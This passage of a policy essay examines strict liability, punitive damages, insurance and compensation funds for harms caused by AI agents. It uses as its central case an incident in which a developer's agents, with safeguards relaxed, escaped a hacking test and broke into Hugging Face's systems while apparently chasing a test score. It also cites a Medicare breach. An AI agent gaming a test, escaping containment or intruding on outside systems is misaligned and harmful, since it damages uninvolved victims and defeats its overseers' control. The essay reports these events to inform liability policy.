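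A legislature could close the gap completely. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, proposes a model state law that would bar the defence that a model "acted on its own" or seemed to have intent. Weil supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would go further. Their principle is that somebody should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it, the developer would be liable, however careful it had been.

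This approach would also cover more of Hugging Face's losses. A human who broke into the company's computers would have committed an intentional wrong, and the limits on recovering purely financial loss mainly restrict negligence claims. California requires a victim of computer trespass to show some damage or disruption to its system, which Hugging Face could probably do because it had to rebuild clusters of machines.

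| | Would it cover the July attack? | Would Hugging Face recover its clean-up costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Doubtful, because stopping the tests would have prevented the attack | Probably not, because the doctrine covers only physical harm |
| Wild animal | Yes, if a court accepted the analogy | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Employee | Yes, but only after a change in the law | Probably |

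### When a loss exceeds the developer's assets

No liability rule can make a company pay money it doesn't have. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss. That costs society an average of $500 million a year. If the developer has $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would refuse to spend $200 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though society would gain a net average of $300 million a year.

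The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. An automatic cut-off that reduced the possible loss from $500 billion to $100 billion would save society $400 million a year but save the developer nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. In a sudden disaster, when nobody has time to step in, such a cut-off may be the most useful precaution.

Companies in other industries have faced liability they could not pay. In July 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The small railway that operated it had C$25 million in liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy the following month. A settlement fund of more than C$400 million came almost entirely from other companies connected with the shipment. There might be no such companies to help compensate an AI agent's victims.

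Weil recommends compulsory insurance, but he accepts that some risks are too large to insure or would hit too many policyholders at once. For those risks, he proposes punitive damages.

### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss, normally to punish outrageous behaviour. Weil would use them to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. When a small accident reveals that a developer has been running a risk of disaster, the court would add a charge for that risk while the developer can still pay it.

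The size of the charge follows from the probabilities. Let p be the chance that the developer's conduct causes a small harm, and q the chance that it causes a disaster costing H. Society's expected loss from the disaster is qH. Since the court can collect only when the small harm occurs, the punitive award P has to satisfy pP = qH, so:

P = qH / p

Suppose the conduct has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million harm and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion harm. The expected loss from the larger harm is $10 million per developer. On average, one of every 100 developers who take this risk will end up in court over the smaller harm, and that developer has to pay the expected loss from the larger harm for all 100. The award is $10 million divided by 1%, or $1 billion, which is 100 times the victim's loss.

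This slightly overstates the charge, because a developer with assets would already expect to pay part of the larger loss. If it had $50 billion, its expected share of the $10 million would be $500,000, and the right award would be $950 million. The method fails for a small company, because a start-up with $200 million can't pay a $1 billion award, and the threat of punitive damages deters it no more than the threat of bankruptcy already did.

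Weil concedes that the risk of a much larger harm may have been small in July, since the evidence suggested that the agents were only trying to do well on the test. But he points out that once OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards and the models had escaped, that narrow goal was the only remaining protection against such a harm.

The remedy also assumes that precautions against small accidents make disasters less likely. Suppose a developer made small break-ins ten times rarer by blocking its agents from the websites they most often attacked, without reducing the chance of a disaster. If the award stayed at $1 billion, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall from $10 million to $1 million. To keep them at $10 million, courts would have to notice the change and raise the award to $10 billion. They would do better to reserve large awards for accidents that resemble the feared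 disaster, such as an escape from a test network.

### The constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. In 1996 it rejected an award of $2 million to a man who had lost about $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In 2003 it rejected an award of $145 million against the insurer State Farm, in a case where the actual loss was $1 million. The Court added that few awards far beyond a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will be lawful.

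A ratio of 100 to 1 is well outside that range. At nine to one, the developer in the example would pay $90 million in punitive damages for its $10 million accident. Since the accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $900,000, less than a tenth of the $10 million that the risk of disaster costs society.

The ratio is a guideline, and one earlier decision helps Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. But in 2007, in a case against the tobacco company Philip Morris, the Court explained that the potential harm that counts in this comparison is harm to the person suing. A jury may consider the danger to other people in judging how bad the conduct was, but it may not punish the defendant directly for harming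 them. Almost all of a $1 trillion loss would fall on people other than Hugging Face. The 2007 rule is therefore a more serious problem for Weil's proposal than the ratio, because the purpose of the award is to charge for danger to other people.

State law creates another obstacle. In most cases, California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company pays them only if a senior person took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly employed someone dangerous. A careful developer could be strictly liable for the victim's loss but would owe no punitive damages, so it would not be charged for the larger risk in the very cases for which Weil wants strict liability.

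A legislature could avoid much of this by making the charge a civil penalty, payable to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but judges tend to give more weight to an amount set by a legislature than to one chosen by a jury. A penalty would also prevent a windfall. Under Weil's formula, a victim that lost $10 million could receive more than $1 billion, while companies that faced the same danger and escaped harm would get nothing. Georgia already takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases for its treasury, after deducting a share of the legal costs.

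### Estimating the larger risk

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of q, which nobody can measure. The table holds constant the 1% chance of a $10 million harm and the $1 trillion size of the disaster, and varies only the probability of the disaster.

| Chance of the disaster | Punitive damages in each small case | Ratio to the victim's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
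| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 1 to 1 |

Experts could support any of these rows in good faith, because test runs without a catastrophe put only a loose upper bound on the risk. Juries could choose high or low numbers on the same facts, and a jury that had just heard how agents broke into a company might choose a high one.

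Awarding no punitive damages because q is hard to estimate treats the risk as zero, which is almost certainly too low. But the uncertainty is a good reason not to let each jury decide for itself. A statute could set fixed multiples of the victim's loss for facts that a court can establish, such as whether the developer had switched off safeguards, whether its agents escaped, and whether they reached a hospital or a power grid. The multiples would be rough guesses, but developers would know them before they ran a test.

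### Trahan's draft and the model state bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, so it is aimed at helping victims who never bought anything from the developer.

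Under a rule like Trahan's, Hugging Face would mainly have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. It could avoid a dispute over OpenAI's safeguards, which would decide the case under Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill.

Such a law would fill the main gap that negligence law leaves if it covered the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing credentials, but it would help Hugging Face very little if it followed the Restatement and covered only physical harm. To help the company, it would also have to apply to models that a developer runs only internally, like the one that did most of the damage in July.

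Liability may have better political prospects than licensing, because the administration already says that developers should be responsible for what they build. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but Eastland reports that the Force did not specify the consequences. Bessent's preference for existing law also falls well short of support for a new rule that would hold even careful companies liable.

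The Future of Life Institute has drafted a narrower law for the states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms and treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, an older term for an abnormally dangerous one. According to the bill's findings, such harms could be too large for a victim, or a company that uses the model, to absorb or insure. But a developer might not be able to absorb them either. The threat of liability is therefore weakest for catastrophes, and a law limited to them would leave out the small accidents that Weil's remedy needs.

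Developers may also use contracts to pass liability on. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can't stop an outsider from suing the developer, but if it requires the customer to reimburse the developer afterwards, a customer such as a hospital could end up paying for a defect it had no way to find or fix. The Institute's model product liability law would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses.

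### Objections to strict liability

Developers can argue that strict liability would stop useful work, because a company would pay for all the harm it causes but earn only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits, cause an expected $300 million in harm, and earn its developer a profit of $200 million before damages. Strict liability would make the project unprofitable, although society would gain $700 million from it. This problem is smaller for products whose customers pay close to their full value, and governments can subsidise research that benefits everyone. Negligence law has the opposite problem, because careful developers don't pay for the harm they still cause.

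The objection is stronger for safety tests. Suppose a hacking test causes small accidents that cost outsiders $10 million on average, and what the developer learns from it lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Society gains $50 million. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it gains only $5 million, and under strict liability it would skip the test rather than pay $10 million for the accidents. Large punitive awards would make it even less willing to test. Strict liability therefore works better alongside a legal duty to test dangerous models.

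Critics also worry that only the largest companies could survive such a rule. OpenAI could absorb a $100 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up. But a start-up with $20 million can't lose more than that, however dangerous its agents are, so it can take risks that a larger competitor would have to pay for. A large developer could exploit the same limit by moving its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with little money. Courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts, although they will hold the parent liable for what it did itself. Requiring every developer of dangerous agents to show that it could pay for a serious accident would address both problems, but it would also make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

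Concealment is a more difficult problem. Weil notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without discovering whose model had attacked it. Suppose a developer finds that its agents caused a $10 million loss, and that it would owe $10 million in compensation plus $1 billion in punitive damages if identified. If the victim has only a 20% chance of identifying the developer unaided, staying silent costs the developer an expected $202 million, while confessing costs $1.01 billion.

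A law could cut punitive damages by 90% for companies that report promptly. Reporting would then cost $110 million, less than staying silent, but the developer would pay only a tenth of the charge for the larger risk. If the law kept the full charge, reporting would be cheaper than silence only if a developer caught hiding an incident had to pay more than $5.05 billion in total. That would put punitive damages even further above the Supreme Court's usual ratio, although courts allow more for deliberate deceit. Raising the chance of discovery would be more practical, and the law could do this by requiring developers to keep logs that their agents can't alter and to let outsiders inspect them.

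Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, have the strongest complaint because they cannot control the copies. Keith reports that panellists at a congressional event in October said liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would hold the original developer responsible unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. That exception would rarely help open-weight developers, because people strip the safeguards from open models so often that a developer should foresee it.

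Weil favours a more lenient principle. If a criminal downloaded an open model and used it to attack a hospital, the criminal would be liable, but the developer would not be if it had been careful. The hospital might never find the criminal, and would then bear the loss itself. Strict liability for open models would shift that loss to the developer, but would leave researchers and small businesses with fewer free models. A reasonable compromise would exempt models that testing shows can't break into computer systems unaided, which would protect most open releases. Developers of more dangerous models can't recall them to correct mistakes after publication, which is a reason to make those developers pay for the harm.

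## Insurance and compensation funds for very large losses

A victim can win a lawsuit and still go unpaid if the developer has run out of money. Insurance and compensation funds address this by collecting money from many companies and using it to pay for an accident at any one of them. They work well for ordinary losses, but a sudden loss of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars could exceed what insurers and developers have set aside.

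### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers look for losses that are numerous and independent, occur at a known rate, and are limited in size. A sudden AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover them in more than 99 years out of 100. Now suppose all 1,000 companies depend on one AI model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer gets no claims in most years and then $10 billion in claims in one day. It would need 50 times as much in reserve to offer the same cover.

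Weaker links between the losses also cause trouble. If each company's loss has a standard deviation of σ, and any two losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across n companies is:

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If an insurer covers 1,000 companies whose losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per company is about 3% of σ, the standard deviation of a single company's loss, so the insurer can predict its costs well. If the correlation between companies' losses is only 0.1, that figure stays above 31% of σ however many companies the insurer covers. Weil and colleagues expected most AI agents to run on models from a handful of developers, so one faulty model could fail in many businesses at once.

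The rate is also unknown, since Anthropic's two searches of its own records produced figures that differed by a factor of more than 2,500. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people make too much of missing data. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very few accidents to study, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years was roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that testing an AI system to its limits is much cheaper than testing a reactor. He worries more about how quickly the technology changes, because a reactor runs for decades but a developer may replace a model before an insurer has finished measuring it.

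Weil and colleagues suggest that the failure of an AI system running critical infrastructure could cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An insurer can protect itself by setting a limit on each policy, but victims then bear any loss above that limit.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a study that applied the insurance industry's nine usual tests of insurability to generative AI. Generative AI failed outright on the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and unequal information between insurer and customer. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether it has safety controls, so they may charge a careless customer the same as a careful one.

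### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance doesn't mention AI. More than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover fall under such "silent" policies, according to a figure from the broker Aon cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have begun adding exclusions to protect themselves. The American insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

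In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

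CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counted 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-year. These figures count filings and approvals, which don't show how widely insurers apply the exclusions. AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

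The exclusions would have little effect on a claim like Hugging Face's, because standard American liability policies already don't treat electronic data as tangible property. The exclusions would matter much more if an agent injured hospital patients.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. But some were discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations, when victims would most need the cover. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and will advise its clients to avoid those that do.

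A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but with low limits. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million, and according to CSIS, the highest limits on the market are between $25 million and $50 million per customer. Bloomberg Law reports that some of these policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Such an exclusion could defeat a claim about almost any frontier model.

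The largest AI developers can't buy enough insurance to cover very large losses. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, when it filed to sell shares to the public, warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, could cover.

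### How ordinary policies would treat the July attack

Existing insurance may be enough for a loss the size of Hugging Face's. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. Hugging Face's policy, if it had one, could therefore pay for the investigation, data restoration and lost business without proof that OpenAI was careless. The insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI.

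OpenAI's insurance is less likely to pay. A company's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on other people, and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company. Liability insurance pays victims only if the insured company owes them money, so it can't help a victim whose claim fails in court.

The payment also depends on how the policy counts events. Suppose 700 agents cause a $21 million loss. For each event, the customer bears the first $1 million and the insurer pays up to $10 million of the rest. If the attack is one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If it is three separate attacks costing $7 million each, the insurer pays $6 million for each, or $18 million. If each agent's actions are a separate event costing $30,000, the insurer pays nothing because every loss is below $1 million.

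### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Insurance can make customers careless because somebody else pays for their accidents, but it can also make them safer if the insurer inspects the business and charges less for good precautions. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. New technology also contributed to the decline.

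Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. The history of cyber insurance partly supports their view. Trout, who responds to them, concedes that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurers' costs but did not make their customers safer.

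His best reply is that even crude premiums would help. A premium based only on how many agents a developer runs would ignore how carefully it runs them, but unlike negligence law, it would make the developer pay more for running more agents.

David Sacks, now on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if their company's staff had reported a safety problem under the White House accord. This would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.

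### How the United States pays for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't offer unlimited cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the companies' liability and guarantee victims some compensation. The table uses current figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

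| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurers of the site that had the accident | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million | $16.3 billion |
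| Anything further | Whoever Congress chooses | Not fixed | No guarantee |

The average premium for a site's $500 million policy is about $1.5 million a year. Ignoring running costs, insurers would break even if they paid out the full amount once in about 330 years of a site's operation.

Reactor owners pay nothing into the second layer until the damage from an accident exceeds the first. They then share the excess equally among the reactors, whether or not they had anything to do with the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The law limits each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take about seven years. If the payouts would use more than 15% of the funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for whom to pay first. The $16.3 billion also caps what the industry owes, and Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims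 need more.

In return for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Lawyers call this channelling, because every claim goes to one company even if a supplier was at fault.

The scheme worked quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurance adjusters were ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced money for living expenses. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. But the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. The total cost of about $71 million never reached the second layer, and the $15 billion part of the scheme remains untested.

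Almost every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, and many may soon exclude harm caused by AI. Victims of a nuclear accident can claim from a separate system that has no equivalent for AI.

### A shared layer for AI developers

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses, in stages. The second layer is the hardest part to copy. A $15 billion layer costs the nuclear industry about $158 million per reactor. Split among six AI developers, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, the same layer would cost each company $2.5 billion.

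The largest developers could afford that today. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to the reading of its accounts in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so its share would be about 2% of that. The amount is more likely to be too small to compensate victims than too large for the companies to pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A $15 billion layer would cover 15% of that. The company sells AI insurance, and nobody has enough data to check its estimate.

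More seriously, the accident could weaken all six companies just when their payments were due. Customers might abandon AI agents, governments might order every developer to stop running similar models, and investors might sell shares across the industry. Some of the companies also own stakes in others, as Google does in Anthropic. If three of the six couldn't pay, the layer would shrink to $7.5 billion. Making the other three cover the shortfall would double their bills to $5 billion each, and might cause one of them to fail too.

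Nuclear operators can also fail together. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, so other operators had to help pay for the accident while their own nuclear plants earned nothing. Those companies could still sell electricity from coal and gas, but a company that sells only AI would have no other income if its systems were shut down.

Collecting the money before a disaster would solve much of this problem. Six developers paying $250 million a year each would build a $15 billion fund in ten years, before interest. The fund would hold only $1.5 billion after the first year, so the government would have to lend it the rest if a disaster came early. Lawmakers could also widen the group that pays. If 1,000 large business users of AI split the same $15 billion, each would owe $15 million, and an accident that ruined several developers would be unlikely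 to ruin most of their customers.

Contributions should also depend on risk. With equal shares, a developer that rarely tests dangerous agents would pay as much as one that runs thousands of them. The computing power each company uses to run agents would be a rough measure of its risk, much like the number of reactors, which determines each company's contribution in the nuclear scheme.

Trout would prefer AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial reason to check on the others, and a dangerous one would pay higher premiums. If developers refused, he suggests, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and require insurers to provide it through a joint pool. The nuclear power industry uses both mutuals and pools. He is less keen on captives, the subsidiaries that companies such as Google and Microsoft set up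 to insure themselves, because a subsidiary has little power over its parent.

Channelling liability to one party would also be harder for AI. Tran points out that a nuclear operator is a large company with a licence and a fixed site, while responsibility for an AI system may be spread among a developer, several companies that adapt its model, and the business that uses it. Many of these companies are too small to pay. Liability for the July attack would have been simple to channel, since OpenAI both built and ran the models. If a hospital's AI agent attacked someone, channelling the claim to the model's developer would usually be fairer than sending it to the hospital, which can't inspect or retrain the model.

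### Oil spills, terrorism and vaccine injuries

American law has tried other ways to pay for losses that insurers or courts handle badly.

| | Who pays | Does fault matter? | How fast is it? | Does it reward safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-spill fund | The polluter up to a limit, then a fund financed largely by a tax on oil | Only for the limit, which a grossly negligent polluter loses | A claimant can go to the fund if the polluter hasn't settled within 90 days | Yes, up to the limit, because the fund can recover money from the polluter |
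| Terrorism reinsurance | Insurers first, then mostly the US Treasury | No, but officials must certify the attack | As fast as the victim's own insurer pays | Very little, because the Treasury charges no premium beforehand |
| Vaccine injury programme | A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease it prevents | No | Often more than two years | No, because every manufacturer pays the same rate |

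The oil-spill law is the most useful model for compensating victims of AI agents. Congress passed it in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker ran aground in Alaska. It lets people recover profits they lose because of damage to natural resources or someone else's property, so a fisherman can claim even though he doesn't own the polluted water. A similar rule for AI would help a hotel that lost bookings because an agent had disabled an airline's computers. The polluter also remains liable, so the fund can pay victims before anyone settles who was to blame.

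Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then suddenly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout describes how building projects stalled because lenders often required this cover. Congress then agreed to share future losses. An insurer first pays an amount equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines of business concerned, and the Treasury pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $2 billion in claims would pay $560 million, and the government would pay $1.44 billion. The government can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders.

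This programme wouldn't cover an attack like July's. It applies only if an individual or individuals acted to coerce the public or influence the government, and an AI agent trying to fool a scorer did neither. Congress would need to write a new trigger that depended on the damage rather than on anyone's motive.

The vaccine programme has a good way to deal with the difficulty of proving causation. It publishes a table of injuries, and if one of them appears within a set time after a vaccination, officials presume that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. An AI fund could make similar presumptions from computer logs. If the logs showed that an agent had entered a company's network and the company's files disappeared within a day, the fund would presume that the agent had deleted them.

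Tran notes that an international program based on this idea compensated people injured by Covid-19 vaccines in poorer countries, including conflict zones where courts barely functioned. But vaccination protects everyone, which makes public funding easier to justify. AI developers work mainly for profit, and Tran warns that a state-backed fund could leave the public with the losses while the companies kept the gains.

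### When the damage crosses a border

A foreign victim must also find a court that will hear the case and then get the company to obey the judgment. Treaties on nuclear accidents and oil spills address both problems.

Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, a nuclear operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims normally claim in the country where the accident happened. Tran describes three layers of compensation: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each country set its own ceiling on liability. For years, victims in a country that had joined one convention could not claim under it for an accident in a country that had joined the other. The Soviet Union had joined neither, and paid no compensation to other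 countries for Chernobyl.

Under an AI treaty, it would be hard to decide where an accident happened. In the Medicare breach, the agent was running on OpenAI's machines and the portal was in Australia. A rule requiring victims to bring claims in the developer's country would concentrate most of the world's claims in American courts. Letting victims claim in their own countries would be fairer, provided American courts had to enforce the judgments.

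The oil-pollution conventions make a tanker's owner strictly liable up to a limit and require the owner to carry insurance. An international fund pays toward losses above that limit, using levies on companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. Buyers therefore share the cost with carriers, and business users of AI could share it with developers in the same way. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, likely claims exceeded the fund's own limit by so much that the fund at first paid only 15% of each proven loss. Governments then created an additional fund that raises the total available to roughly $1 billion for countries that join. The United States has stayed outside these conventions and relies on its own fund.

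The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes governments pay instead of companies. A country that launches an object into space, or allows a launch from its territory, is liable for all the damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault or a cap. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Victims depend on their own governments to make the claim, and a claims commission's decision is binding only if both countries have agreed to be bound by it.

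Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could have claimed compensation from the US government for the Medicare breach without proving that OpenAI was careless. The US government would then have had a strong financial reason to supervise OpenAI's tests. But the United States is unlikely to sign a treaty with such a rule, because it is home to so many frontier developers and would face most of the claims. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to obstruct any treaty on liability. A more realistic start would be a fund among a few allied countries, financed by a charge on every developer that sells in them, though it would collect nothing from developers that don't.

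### Certain payment or a subsidy for risk

A capped scheme gives victims a sum they can count on, but critics argue that the cap subsidises dangerous work. Both can be true, depending on how rich the responsible company is.

Suppose a developer's agents cause $40 billion of damage. Under a scheme capped at $15 billion and shared equally among six companies, the victims get $15 billion. If the developer had only $1 billion, the victims would have got $1 billion without the scheme, so they gain $14 billion. But if the developer had $100 billion, a successful lawsuit could have recovered the whole $40 billion. The cap then costs the victims $25 billion and lets the developer pay $2.5 billion instead of $40 billion.

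BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows that a liability cap can be far lower than the loss it applies to. American law limited BP's liability for economic damage to $75 million. BP waived the limit and, under pressure from the White House, agreed to set aside $20 billion. Victims shouldn't have to rely on a company's willingness to pay more than the law requires.

The usual argument for a liability cap, that nobody will invest without one, is weak for frontier AI, although it was persuasive for nuclear power in 1957. Anthropic told investors that it might face large uninsured losses, yet according to Bloomberg Law its share offering reportedly drew orders for about six times the shares available.

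Japan's experience shows that a compensation fund doesn't require a cap on liability. The operator of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability and couldn't pay, so the government created a body that advances it the money and collects repayments from it and the other nuclear companies. Victims have received more than ¥10 trillion, several times the American cap. An AI fund could work the same way, paying victims first and then recovering as much as possible from the developer responsible. The developer would still go bankrupt in the worst cases, and taxpayers would probably bear part of the loss, but a developer that could afford to pay for all the harm would have to.

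### Losses that money can't repair

Compensation can support a dead patient's family, but it can't bring the patient back, make a stolen medical record private again, or retrieve a model's weights once strangers have copied them. After a large enough disaster, victims may also be unable to buy what they need. If an attack destroyed a country's large power transformers, which can take more than a year to build, even fully compensated victims would still be without electricity. A fund can move a loss from victims to companies or taxpayers, but it doesn't reduce the country's total loss. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms civilisation itself, since the companies meant to pay might no longer exist.
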